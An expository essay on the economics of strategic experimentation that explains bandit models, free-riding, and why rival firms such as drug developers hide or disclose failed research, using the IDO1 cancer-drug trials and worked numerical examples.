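# Concealed results and strategic disclosure of failures among competing experimenters

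## Learning from risky trials, one's own and a rival's

Strategic experimentation is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can learn about an uncertain option from their own trials and from one another's. The parties may be drug companies with similar compounds, scientists with the same hypothesis, oil companies at the same unexplored site or AI developers with the same untested safety method. Each trial uses resources, and its result is useful to everyone considering the same option. Often, though, only the party that ran the trial sees the result. If the trial failed and that party doesn't disclose it, the others may spend resources repeating it.

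Economists who have modelled this silence do not all agree that it does harm. In some models hidden failures waste years of work, and in others the parties do at least as well with hidden results as with open ones. The models differ in complicated ways but share a simpler core.

### A failed cancer drug

In early 2018 several drug companies were developing drugs to block IDO1, an enzyme that helps tumours escape the immune system. They hoped these drugs would make existing immunotherapies work better, and small trials had looked promising. Incyte tested its IDO1 blocker, epacadostat, in combination with Merck's drug Keytruda in a trial of more than 700 people with advanced melanoma. On 6 April, in a joint statement with Incyte, Merck (2018) announced that the combination had not delayed the cancer's progress longer than Keytruda alone, and that the trial would stop.

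NewLink Genetics, a smaller company, then ended a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, a decision it said it had made "in the context of the failure of a competitor's trial" (quoted in Krieger 2021, *Trials and Terminations*). Bristol-Myers closed three trials of an IDO blocker it had gained through a $1.25 billion acquisition. *What is the prospect of indoleamine 2,3-dioxygenase 1 inhibition in cancer?* counts 27 trials that companies ended, suspended or withdrew, involving five such compounds, including epacadostat. If Incyte and Merck had been able to conceal their result, the other companies would have had only their own data to go on.

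Krieger's data suggest that this was not unusual. He followed drug projects from 1997 to 2014 in phase II, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. A firm became more than twice as likely to drop a project after the failure of a competitor's drug that used the same biological mechanism against the same disease. The rate of dropping projects rose by 18% when only the mechanism matched, and did not change on average when only the disease matched, even though the firm had just lost a competitor. Krieger roughly estimates that, without this learning, firms would have kept phase II trials running for another 1,683 quarter-years in total, with more than two billion dollars at stake.

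The IDO case is complicated in two ways. NewLink maintained that its drug worked differently from Incyte's, according to Xconomy's *Incyte, Merck Cancer Trial Failure Damages IDO Drugs’ Prospects*, so the two companies were testing related but not identical ideas. The failure was also hard to interpret. A later review, *Indoleamine 2,3-dioxygenase 1 in cancer immunotherapy*, notes that the trial data gave little insight into why the combination had not worked, and developers went on to start seventeen new trials of IDO drugs, many in narrower groups of patients. The standard model removes the first complication by assuming that the option has the same quality for everyone. It keeps the second, because a failure makes the option less likely to be good without ruling it out.

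### The model with one party

Economists call the model a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives the version with several parties on which much of the later work builds, with time running continuously. The version below follows *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), in which time moves in steps.

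In each period a party chooses between a safe option, worth 0, and a risky option that is either good or bad. Each use of the risky option costs $c$. If the option is good, each use pays $m$ with probability $\lambda$ and nothing otherwise. If it is bad, it never pays. One success proves the option good, and the party then uses it in every later period, because the average profit per use, $g = \lambda m - c$, is assumed to be positive. A party experiments, or runs a trial, when it chooses the risky option while still unsure whether it is good.

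"Risky" means only that the return is uncertain. Both $c$ and $m$ apply to the party that runs the trial, and these models leave out harm to outsiders. A trial can therefore be worth running in the models even if bystanders would prefer that nobody ran it.

The party's belief is the probability it assigns to the option being good. Suppose it starts at $p_0$ and the party then sees $n$ failures. A good option fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$, while a bad one does so with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

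$$p_n = \frac{p_0(1-\lambda)^n}{p_0(1-\lambda)^n + 1 - p_0}.$$

Each failure multiplies the odds that the option is good by $1-\lambda$. With a prior of 1/2 and $\lambda = 0.2$, two failures lower the odds from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and the belief from 0.5 to 0.444 to 0.390.

When should the party give up? That depends on its patience, which the discount factor $\delta$ measures: a payoff one period from now is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff today. Failures only push the belief down, so a party on the verge of stopping will certainly stop if its next trial fails. It is really choosing between stopping now and running one last trial. The last trial brings in $p\lambda m - c$ on average straight away, which at low beliefs is a loss. With probability $p\lambda$ it also succeeds, and then the party earns $g$ in every later period. Expressed as an average per period, the two plans come out equal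 when

$$(1-\delta)(p\lambda m - c) + \delta p \lambda g = 0.$$

Substituting $\lambda m = g + c$ and solving for $p$ gives the cut-off, the belief below which the party stops:

$$p^* = \frac{c(1-\delta)}{c(1-\delta) + g\,(1-\delta(1-\lambda))}.$$

Now let $m = 10$, $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, and keep the prior at 1/2. Then $g = 1$ and the cut-off is $p^* = 0.1/0.38$, or about 0.263. After four failures the belief is 0.291, still above the cut-off. A fifth failure lowers it to 0.247, so the party stops.

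The patient party has been losing money on average since its second trial, but it carries on because a success would be worth so much later. A party that cared only about the current period would need a belief of at least $c/(\lambda m)$, here 0.5, that the option is good, and would quit after one failure. The patient party will still sometimes quit too early, because a good option fails five times in a row with probability $0.8^5$, about 33%.

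### Two parties and a planner

Now a second party faces the same choice. The two take turns, each moving once per period. Neither party's success hurts the other, so they learn from each other without competing. One case Keller and colleagues had in mind was health authorities in different places deciding how many patients should get a new drug.

The benchmark is a planner who sees every result and directs both parties to maximise their joint payoff. One of the parties moves every half-period, so the planner faces the single party's problem with a discount factor of $\sqrt{\delta}$ per move, about 0.949 in the example. The formula then gives a cut-off of 0.176, which the belief crosses at the seventh failure, so the planner's optimum is seven trials, compared with five for a party on its own.

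The table shows where the two extra trials come from. It compares each trial's expected immediate loss with the expected later gain from a success, as if that trial were the last. Proof that the option is good is worth 9 to the party that finds it (a profit of 1 per period, starting next period) and about 18.5 to the pair.

| Failures so far | Belief | Loss on the next trial | Later gain to the party running it | Later gain to both |
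|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.173 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

After five failures, the next trial costs 0.51. It is worth 0.91 to the two parties together but only 0.44 to the one who runs it, so the planner would have it run, but neither party will choose to run it.

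### Free-riding when everyone sees the results

Renault and colleagues show that when there is no planner and every action and result is public, two parties taking turns give a bad option exactly as many trials in total as one party would alone. This holds in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every set of strategies and beliefs in which beliefs follow from what the parties observe and no party gains by changing its own strategy. In the example, the two parties run five trials in total.

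Nobody experiments below the planner's cut-off, since at least one party would expect to lose overall and could do better by playing safe. So the trials must end at some point, and whoever runs the last one knows that nobody will experiment again if it fails. That party is in the same position as a party on its own, so it goes ahead only if the belief is above the single-party cut-off. The parties also can't both stop for good while the belief is above that cut-off, because either would do better by carrying on alone.

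Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, find the same threshold for parties who move at the same time, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. In their working version, simultaneous moves can make the total one more or one less than the single-party number, so it would be four, five or six here. Four would require a prior chosen to land exactly on the cut-off.

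Free-riding, or holding back from trials in the hope of learning from someone else's, also affects the timing. After four failures, one trial is left that is privately worth running. The party whose turn it is expects to net 0.10 by running it, a gain of 0.52 minus a loss of 0.42. If it waits and the other party runs the trial half a period later, it learns the result in time for its own next turn and keeps the whole 0.52. So it would rather wait if it expects the other to go ahead, and the other party has the same incentive. The rule "experiment whenever the belief is above 0.263" is therefore not an equilibrium from that point. In some equilibria the five trials happen one after another, and in others the parties stall.

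In the symmetric equilibrium that Keller and colleagues construct, experimentation stops at the single-party cut-off however many parties there are. The planner's cut-off falls as the number of parties grows, because more of them would profit from a success, so the shortfall in experimentation grows too.

This benchmark holds up well, but it assumes that one success settles the question. If a success is only encouraging, a pioneer may experiment beyond the single-party cut-off to draw others back in, because it could still learn from their later trials. Bolton and Harris first described this encouragement effect in 1999, and Keller and Rady set out the conditions for it in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010). The shortfall can also shrink when time is continuous. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which parties swap roles over ever smaller steps and gather nearly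 the efficient amount of information, though too slowly. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues point to more elaborate continuous-time strategies that overcome free-riding.

### What a party can hide

The parties run too few trials when they share their results, so the effect of concealment is not obvious. It might cause wasteful repetition, or it might make up some of the shortage.

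In the extreme case, the two parties have no contact at all. Each runs up to five trials of its own, so a bad option gets ten in total, three more than the planner would order. Despite this over-experimentation, each party still has a 33% chance of abandoning a good option, whereas the planner's seven shared trials would reduce the risk to 21% for both. The pair's expected joint payoff from the first move is 5.33 under the planner, 5.03 with public results if nobody stalls, and 3.87 in isolation. In this example, isolation therefore lowers the payoff much more than free-riding does.

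Real parties are seldom that isolated. They may see that a competitor is still at work, hear it claim progress, or notice when it gives up. Economists have built separate models for these situations, and the differences between them matter a great deal. Heidhues and colleagues let parties hide their results but exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. Renault and colleagues allow no messages, so each party sees only the other's choices. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007) and Murto and Välimäki (2011) assume that a party that stops cannot restart. Bonatti and Hörner (2011) make results public and effort hidden. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, hide both actions and results, except that a success becomes public. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The effects of rivalry on scientific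 progress under public vs private learning*, compare open and hidden results among scientists racing to publish first.

| Hidden from the other party | What it can still observe | Winner takes all? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Results and actions | No | Keller and colleagues |
| Results | Actions and cheap talk | No | Heidhues and colleagues |
| Results | Actions | No | Renault and colleagues |
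| Results | Actions, with stopping final | No | Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille; Murto and Välimäki |
| Results | Whether the other has stopped to publish | Yes | Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues |
| Actions, in the form of effort | Results | No | Bonatti and Hörner |
| Results and actions together | Successes only | Yes | Akcigit and Liu |

The third column matters as much as the first. A party gains from another's wasted time in itself only when the winner takes all, because a competitor stuck on a dead end, a line of research already found to yield nothing, cannot win while it stays there.

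## Why a firm hides a dead end from its rival

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm keeps a dead end secret because it gains when its rival wastes time. They had drug research in mind. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011), the first version of their paper, describes how a company looking for a drug against a given protein tests 5,000 to 10,000 compounds. About 250 go on to further tests, including animal tests, and about five of those are then tested in people. The company records the rest in a private database. Its competitors often try similar compounds but can't see that database.

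### Two firms and two lines of research

The model has a slow firm and a fast firm, and each can work on one line of research at a time. Both start on a risky line, with the same belief $\mu_0$ that it is good. Work on this line eventually produces either a drug worth $V$ or proof that the line is a dead end, worth nothing. There is also a safe line, which is sure to lead to a smaller prize $s$, though nobody knows how soon. For example, a new approach to treating cancer would be a risky line, and an improved version of an existing drug would be a safe one. On either line, the first firm to reach the prize takes all of it, and a firm that leaves a line can't return to it.

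The slow firm reaches outcomes at a rate of $\lambda_1$ per month and the fast firm at $\lambda_2$. Each firm's rate is the same on both lines, and a firm takes as long to learn that the risky line is bad as to learn that it is good. Research costs a firm $c$ per outcome on average. The risky line has the higher expected payoff at the start and the safe line is profitable, so $\mu_0 V > s > c$.

A firm has to patent a success, which makes it public, but its rival can't see which line the firm is working on or whether it has hit a dead end. In the two-option model of the previous section, each failure only made a party more doubtful. Here a single outcome settles the question, so a firm can know something for certain that would be useful to its rival.

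The examples below use values for these quantities that Akcigit and Liu chose to resemble the drug industry. The drug is worth \$1.4 billion, the safe prize is worth \$87 million, and research costs \$63 million per outcome. One in six risky lines is good. With $\lambda_1 = 0.026$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.065$, the slow firm takes 38 months on average to reach an outcome, and the fast firm takes 15. Both discount the future at $r = 0.004$ a month, or 5% a year.

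A planner who sees everything would keep both firms on the risky line until one reached an outcome, tell the other at once, and move both to the safe line, never splitting them between the two. Racing wastes nothing in this model because two firms on the same line finish sooner at the same cost per outcome. Akcigit and Liu show that competition is efficient when a line's return is known. The losses described below all come from what the firms don't tell each other.

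### What silence is worth

Suppose the slow firm finds that the risky line is a dead end. Only the safe line is left to win. If it tells the fast firm, the fast firm moves to the safe line too, and the two race for the prize. Writing $\Lambda$ for $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, the race is worth

$$W_{\text{tell}} = \frac{\lambda_1 (s-c)}{\Lambda + r}$$

to the slow firm. If it says nothing, it has the safe line to itself until the fast firm discovers the dead end on its own, which happens at rate $\lambda_2$. Only then does the race begin. So silence is worth

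$$W_{\text{hide}} = \frac{\lambda_1(s-c) + \lambda_2 W_{\text{tell}}}{\Lambda + r},$$

and the gain from hiding is the difference between the two,

$$W_{\text{hide}} - W_{\text{tell}} = \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 (s-c)}{(\Lambda + r)^2}.$$

With the drug-industry values, hiding the dead end is worth \$11.1 million to the slow firm and disclosing it is worth \$6.6 million, so the slow firm gains \$4.5 million by hiding it. The fast firm loses far more, about \$48 million if the slow firm finds the dead end right at the start.

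The expression for the gain is symmetric in the two speeds, so the fast firm has the same motive to hide the dead end when it finds it. Its gain is slightly smaller because the slow firm will eventually leave the risky line anyway.

The firm gains from hiding a dead end whenever $s$ exceeds $c$, however small the margin, because in the model nobody sees the firm move and nobody rewards it for disclosing the failure. If the safe line's net return $s-c$ were zero, the firm would have no reason to prefer silence. At a net return of \$1, hiding is worth 19 cents, so the slow firm would let its rival spend some \$43 million on a line that the slow firm knew was worthless.

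A 19-cent gain is so small that a little goodwill, or one scientist's wish to publish, would be enough to tip the decision, so it shouldn't be taken as a prediction about real companies. At that margin, the payments Akcigit and Liu propose for reported dead ends would also need to be only small. The \$4.5 million is a stronger motive, but it shrinks with time because the rival may already know about the dead end. A year into the race, the fast firm has a 56% chance of still working on a bad line, which cuts the slow firm's expected gain from hiding to about \$2.5 million.

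### What a firm learns from its rival's silence

Each firm knows that its rival would hide a dead end, so it can't conclude from silence that the rival is still experimenting. Suppose the rival reaches outcomes at rate $\lambda$ and has announced nothing for $t$ months.

If the risky line is good, the absence of a patent means that the rival has reached no outcome yet, because it would have patented the drug. In that case, the probability of no outcome by time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

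If the line is bad, the rival may again have reached no outcome, with the same probability. But it may also have found the dead end, switched quietly and not yet finished on the safe line. That means exactly one outcome in $t$ months, which has probability $\lambda t\, e^{-\lambda t}$. Silence is therefore $1 + \lambda t$ times as likely when the line is bad, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + (1-\mu_0)(1+\lambda t)e^{-\lambda t}} = \frac{\mu_0}{1 + (1-\mu_0)\lambda t}.$$

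Good and bad lines take equally long to produce an outcome, so the firm learns nothing from its own lack of results and grows more pessimistic only because of the rival.

A simpler argument gives the same result. If the rival is still on the risky line, it has found nothing and the line is as promising as it was on the first day, but if the rival has left, the line is dead. So the belief is $\mu_0$ times the probability that the rival is still there. For the slow firm watching the fast one, the numbers are as follows.

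| Months of silence | Chance that the fast firm is still on the risky line | Slow firm's belief that the line is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.167 |
| 12 | 61% | 0.101 |
| 24 | 43% | 0.072 |
| 36 | 34% | 0.056 |

After three years, the slow firm thinks it about twice as likely as not that its rival has found a dead end and kept quiet. The fast firm is less worried because it expected less news from a slow rival, and its belief at that point is still 0.094.

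### When each firm leaves

In Akcigit and Liu's equilibrium, both firms start on the risky line, and a firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe line without telling its rival. The slow firm also switches if it has found and heard nothing by a deadline $T$. The fast firm has no deadline and stays until there is an outcome.

With the drug-industry values, the deadline is 36 months. At that point the slow firm is indifferent between the two lines. An outcome on the safe line would bring it \$87 million. An outcome on the risky line is worth the same in total: about \$79 million for the chance that it is the drug, \$6.6 million because the firm could still compete for the safe prize afterwards, and \$1.3 million for the chance that it is a dead end the fast firm hasn't found yet. The slow firm could hide such a dead end in turn, which keeps it on the risky line slightly longer.

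The deadline comes later if the risky line is more likely to be good or the drug is worth more. It comes earlier if the safe prize is larger or the rival is faster, since a faster rival's silence is stronger evidence against the risky line. Once the slow firm has left the risky line, its silence is no longer evidence about that line, so the fast firm's belief that the line is good stops falling.

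A firm can't hide a dead end forever, because success on the safe line reveals it. Before the deadline, a firm works on the safe line only if it knows the risky line is a dead end. If the fast firm patents the safe product in month 20, the slow firm learns that the risky line is worthless and the safe prize is gone, so it leaves the field. If the slow firm patents it in month 40, the fast firm learns nothing about the risky line, since the slow firm would have been on the safe line by then anyway.

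Akcigit and Liu prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome without randomisation when the firms' speeds and the two lines' payoffs differ enough. Firms of similar speed could also coordinate on which leaves first.

### Repeating a dead end and abandoning a good line

Hiding results causes two kinds of inefficiency. A firm may keep working on a line of research that its rival knows is a dead end, which is the plainest form of over-experimentation. Akcigit and Liu call this the dead-end inefficiency. The slower firm may also abandon a good line because it has misread its rival's silence, which they call early switching.

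In the calibrated model, whenever the line is bad and one firm finds out before the deadline, the other is still working on it. The rates imply that the slow firm repeats its rival's dead end on 57% of all risky lines and the fast firm on 23%. When this happens, the repetition lasts 9.6 months on average for the slow firm and 11.4 for the fast one. The slow firm repeats dead ends more often because its rival usually finds out first, but its deadline limits the wasted work, while the fast firm can continue for much longer.

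Early switching does much less harm. The slow firm reaches its deadline without news on almost 12% of lines, and only about one in eighteen of those is good. When the line is good, the fast firm keeps going and still finds the drug, after another 15 months on average instead of the 11 it would take if both firms had stayed.

Akcigit and Liu measure welfare as the two firms' joint payoff, which excludes patients. When the safe line's net return is only \$1, that payoff would be \$162.9 million with shared information, and secrecy reduces it by \$19.3 million, or 12%. Early switching accounts for about \$24,000 of the loss.

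Rivalry over a single dollar can waste \$19.3 million because it gives a firm a reason to hide a dead end, and that firm doesn't bear the resulting loss. The loss is the money that the uninformed rival keeps spending on the dead end, so its size depends on how expensive the research is and how long the rival remains uninformed.

### The drug-industry figures

The next table compares the calibrated model with and without shared information, using figures from the 2013 working paper. Akcigit and Liu name the same two losses in the abstract of the 2016 journal article.

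| | Hidden results | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years on risky lines per successful risky drug | 14.9 | 11 |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | \$499 million | \$382 million |
| Slow firm's average time on a risky line | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Fast firm's average time on a risky line | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Share of risky drugs found by the slow firm | 28% | 29% |

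Firm-years add up both firms' time, including time spent on lines that fail. One line in six is good, so a success takes six lines on average. Under shared information, the two firms each spend about 11 months on a line, which makes 132 firm-months, or 11 firm-years, per success. Six lines at \$63 million each come to \$378 million, close to the figure in the table.

Secrecy adds almost four firm-years per drug. In a remark on welfare, Akcigit and Liu say that early switching delays the risky drug by almost four years, which appears to refer to this increase. But their parameters suggest that the increase comes from repeated work on dead ends, which adds about eight firm-months per line, or four firm-years over six lines. Early switching slightly reduces the total because the slow firm stops sooner.

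These figures come from a model and don't measure waste in the real drug industry. Akcigit and Liu chose parameters to bring the hidden-results column close to published figures for developing a drug, which were 10 to 15 years (from the industry's trade association, PhRMA) and \$480 million. The close match is therefore a result of how they set up the model. The other column is the model's prediction for the same firms if they shared everything, and its accuracy depends on whether real firms behave as the model's firms do.

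The match is also loose because the 10 to 15 years are the time one drug takes from early research to approval, while the model's 14.9 years are the combined time two firms spend on about six successive lines of research, five of them failures. Akcigit and Liu also built each firm as an average of real ones, using the top 3% of listed drug companies by research spending for the fast firm and the next 3% for the slow one.

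A more serious problem is the stage of research they chose. The one-in-six success rate is the share of drug candidates that pass testing in people. Failures at that stage are often visible to competitors, as Krieger's phase II data from some of the same years show. The assumption of complete secrecy is a much better fit for the thousands of compounds that companies reject in the laboratory, which the calibration doesn't cover.

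Akcigit and Liu also see a hint of severe duplication in the fall in drug approvals per dollar of research spending, which was more than 90% between the early 1960s and the early 2000s. In their model, a lower chance of success or a more valuable drug reduces the number of drugs per dollar. But the decline is weak evidence for concealment, because a lower chance of success would reduce that number even if firms shared every result. If one line in twelve were good instead of one in six, a drug would cost twice as much with no secrecy at all.

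### Which assumptions the result needs

A firm's motive to hide a dead end depends on rivalry over what the firms would do next. Rivalry over the risky drug gives it no reason to hide, because once it knows the line is dead, it has no prize there to protect. Silence would also gain it nothing if each firm had a safe project that the other couldn't take, or if the safe project made no profit. In the IDO1 case, Incyte would have had this reason for secrecy only if NewLink, warned early, would have moved on to something Incyte also wanted. Companies with a single promising compound and few other plans may have little to fear from a competitor that abandons the dead line.

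The ban on returning to an abandoned line matters less for hiding than for early switching. No firm wants to return to a line it knows to be dead, so the motive for silence survives without the ban. The planner's optimum also survives, since Akcigit and Liu prove it for firms that can move back and forth. But at the slow firm's deadline of 36 months, the risky line still offers it \$79 million per outcome on average, for \$63 million of research. If the firm won the safe prize soon afterwards and could return to the risky line, it would have good reason to do so. Its departure would then be temporary, and the loss from early switching would probably be even smaller.

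If firms could move from the safe line to the risky one, a firm could also mislead its rival by starting on the safe line and patenting the product quickly. The rival would conclude that the risky line was a dead end and leave the field, and the firm could then pursue the risky line without competition. Akcigit and Liu examine this strategy in an appendix where firms can make this move and choose their starting line. The strategy isn't profitable if the risky line is valuable enough compared with the safe one and the firms differ enough in speed.

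The assumption that good and bad research lines take equally long to produce outcomes separates the effect of secrecy from ordinary discouragement. If good lines produced outcomes faster, a firm would grow more pessimistic from its own lack of results as well as from its rival's silence. It might then give up early even with full information, so secrecy would no longer be the only cause. If bad lines produced outcomes faster, a firm's own lack of results would make it more optimistic and counteract the effect of its rival's silence. Akcigit and Liu expect their main conclusions to hold in either case, but they leave the analysis to later work.

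In the extreme case, as in the previous section's model, a bad line never produces an outcome. A firm could then hide only a run of failures, which would be weaker evidence than Akcigit and Liu's firms hold.

The harm from secrecy also depends on what the firms are racing to do. In this model, a firm can't claim a prize by stopping early with half a result. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues observe that when rivals can't do this, open results are always better than hidden ones. In their own model, a scientist can publish a modest finding and leave a rival with nothing. Hiding results in that setting sometimes makes scientists less afraid of being beaten, so they work longer on the bigger question.

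*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that receive separate signals about a risky project and compete to invest in it first. When the firms are alike and the winner takes all, the race eliminates all profit whether or not they disclose their signals. When one firm discloses more than the other, a policy that pushes both towards openness can backfire. These firms compete for the uncertain project itself, whereas Akcigit and Liu's firms hide a dead end to protect a different prize.

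## When an experimenter would reveal a failure

In Akcigit and Liu's model, three years of silence leave the slow firm suspecting that its rival has found a dead end. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had each gone further in 1981, arguing that if a party can prove what it knows, its silence should give a bad result away completely.

Suppose a company is selling a compound and has a laboratory report that grades the compound from 1 to 10, with each grade equally likely. The buyer can verify any report it is shown, and it pays a price equal to the grade it expects. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect 5.5, so any seller with a 6 or better would show its report. The buyer can work this out, so it assumes that a silent seller has a grade between 1 and 5, which averages 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then show their reports too, and the average among the silent sellers falls to 2. This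 continues until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument holds only if the buyer knows that a report exists. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. Suppose that half of all sellers have no report and can't prove it. Their compounds still average 5.5, and a seller with a poor grade can now pass for one of them. In equilibrium, sellers with grades of 1 to 4 hide their reports, the others disclose, and a silent seller gets 4.64.

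A firm that has found a dead end is in the same position as Dye's seller with a poor grade. It gains if its rival stays optimistic about the line, and it can pass for a firm that has found nothing yet. A firm that has found nothing can't prove it, because its records show which experiments it ran but not that it ran no others. So unravelling is only partial. Silence makes the rival more doubtful about the line, but only proof of a dead end would take its belief to zero. A public register of experiments under way would put more pressure on firms to disclose, because outsiders would know which firms should have results.

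Whether regulators should make disclosure compulsory also depends on whether firms can prove what they disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) describes a model in which firms learn from one another's disclosures. If firms can make credible disclosures voluntarily, leaving the choice to them produces more efficient investment than a mandate. If they can't, the regulator has to balance the incentive to innovate against learning across firms.

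### Deterrence and reputation

A firm may want to disclose a result if the news will drive its rival out of the field. Most research on this motive concerns progress, not failure. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) models a patent contest in which the leader sometimes publishes interim results even though they help its rival. Publishing shows that the leader is committed to the project, and the rival may give up. Patent records also provide some evidence of deterrence. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) found that US patent applicants in more competitive industries chose to make their applications public sooner. The pattern held when the study used changes in import tariffs as an outside source of variation in competition.

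Newer models add other ways to influence a rival. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025), a leader announces a pending patent to influence what the follower sells now and what it researches later. *Some like it free* describes innovators who give technology away so that rivals will wait and imitate it instead of investing in their own. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study how firms decide whether to reveal a breakthrough made partway through a race. Very large rewards for winning make firms more secretive. So does strong prior-use protection, which lets a firm keep using an invention it developed in secret after someone else patents it.

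Revealing a failure is much less useful for deterring a rival than revealing a success, because the rival learns only that one line is worthless, not that it is behind. In Akcigit and Liu's model, the rival then moves straight to the safe line, which the firm wants for itself. A failure would deter a rival from the whole field only if the rival took it as evidence against other lines too. A firm might hope for this if its first compound had failed but it had a better one against the same target. The IDO1 case shows that one company's failure can discourage others from pursuing their own compounds. But the tactic could easily fail, because rivals that saw the firm carry on would wonder why.

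Reputation is a more promising reason to disclose failures, at least among firms that repeatedly compete with the same rivals. With the drug-industry values, Akcigit and Liu's formulas imply that a contest in which both firms share dead ends is worth about \$11 million more to the slow firm, and nearly \$8 million more to the fast firm, than one in which both hide them. Hiding a single dead end gains either firm at most \$4.5 million. A firm that expected many more contests would therefore lose more by ending the sharing than it would gain by hiding a dead end once.

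This works only if the rival finds out that the firm hid a dead end. Sometimes it would, because a firm that patents the safe product when nobody has reported a dead end reveals that it had found one. But if the rival reaches the dead end itself before then, the firm can claim not to have reached it yet.

Credit also motivates scientists. infoDOCKET's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (2018) summarises a survey of 7,103 faculty researchers in nine fields. They disclosed unpublished results to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. Some, particularly in formulaic fields, also did so to deter others from working on exactly the same problem.

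Akcigit and Liu contrast two cases from mathematics. In the Polymath Project, 27 mathematicians worked on an open problem in public. They posted more than 800 comments, including wrong turns, and solved a generalisation of the problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months to hide what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his proof, he refused to release the flawed version in case someone else repaired it and took the prize.

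### A race in which hidden failures buy time

In the cases covered so far, disclosure has benefited the parties as a group. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021) describes a race in which society may do better if failures stay private.

Two players are considering the same project, which is good with probability $p_0$. A player can launch it at any time, for instance by submitting a paper or marketing a drug. Launching costs $I$ and is irreversible. The first to launch earns 1 if the project is good and nothing otherwise, and the other player earns nothing. Since $p_0 < I$, launching immediately would lose money on average.

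While waiting, each player observes its own free signal, which produces a conclusive failure at rate $\lambda$ if the project is bad and never if it is good. A player that sees no failure therefore grows more confident over time, whereas in the earlier models a lack of success made it more doubtful. A player that sees a failure drops out, and its rival learns of this with probability $x$, so failures are public when $x = 1$ and private when $x = 0$.

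Bobtcheff and colleagues use the values $p_0 = 0.5$, $I = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ for a graph. If we measure time in years and add a discount rate of 5% a year, a player with no rival would wait 4.6 years before launching. By then its signal would have exposed all but 2.5% of bad projects.

With a rival, neither player can afford to wait that long. If launching at some date promised a profit, each would try to launch slightly earlier than the other. The race pushes the launch back to the moment when a player's belief reaches $I$ and the expected profit is zero. With public failures, both players learn from both signals, so their belief that the project is good is

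$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)e^{-2\lambda t}}.$$

It reaches 0.7 after about six months. Both try to launch then, and 43% of bad projects get through.

With private failures, each player has only its own signal, and its belief takes just over a year to reach 0.7. If both players planned to launch on that date, with a coin toss to settle a tie, a player would be more likely to be first when its rival had seen a failure and dropped out. Being first would therefore lower the player's belief to 0.60, and it would lose money on average by launching. Economists call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder that most overestimated the prize. In equilibrium, each player therefore picks a launch date at random from those after the one-year mark. When a launch happens, it comes after 1.5 years on average.

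Part of this delay arises because each player has less information. To separate this effect from the winner's curse, Bobtcheff and colleagues compare private signals with public signals that arrive at half the rate, so that each player sees the same amount of evidence. Players still launch later when the signals are private.

The players gain nothing from openness. They learn faster, but they use the whole advantage to launch sooner, and their expected profit is zero in both cases. The share of bad projects that someone launches is also the same,

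$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1-I}{I},$$

which is 43% here whatever the value of $x$.

Society may still care which regime it has, because launches affect people outside the race. Suppose that a successful launch brings others an extra benefit of $\Delta_S$ and that a failed one does external harm of $\Delta_F$, such as a drug's side effects. Players launch when their own expected profit is zero, so the expected social value of a launch is just

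$$I\Delta_S - (1-I)\Delta_F.$$

If this value is negative, later launches are better and a planner prefers to keep failures private. In the example, the value is negative whenever the outside benefit of a success is less than 43% of the external harm from a failure. If the value is positive, the planner prefers public failures.

The case for privacy is weaker than it may sound, because keeping failures private delays launches, good and bad, by about a year without reducing the average number of bad launches. At a 5% discount rate, this delay reduces the expected social loss by about 5%. If society didn't discount the future, the reduction would be zero.

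The signals are also free, so two players who investigate the same bad project waste nothing. This assumption removes the main cost of secrecy in Akcigit and Liu's model, which is the money spent repeating a dead end. The argument for privacy therefore fits best where evidence is cheap and a premature launch is harmful, and it has little bearing on expensive trials.

In the later version of the paper, Bobtcheff and colleagues show that openness can be harmful because the players are racing. A planner who could set the launch date would always benefit from more openness, because nobody would use the extra information to rush. A regulator that demands a fixed standard of evidence before it approves a drug has some of this control over timing. Bobtcheff and colleagues also let the player that comes second earn something when the project is good. As that payoff rises, more openness becomes desirable,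 so they recommend softening winner-takes-all competition before promoting transparency.

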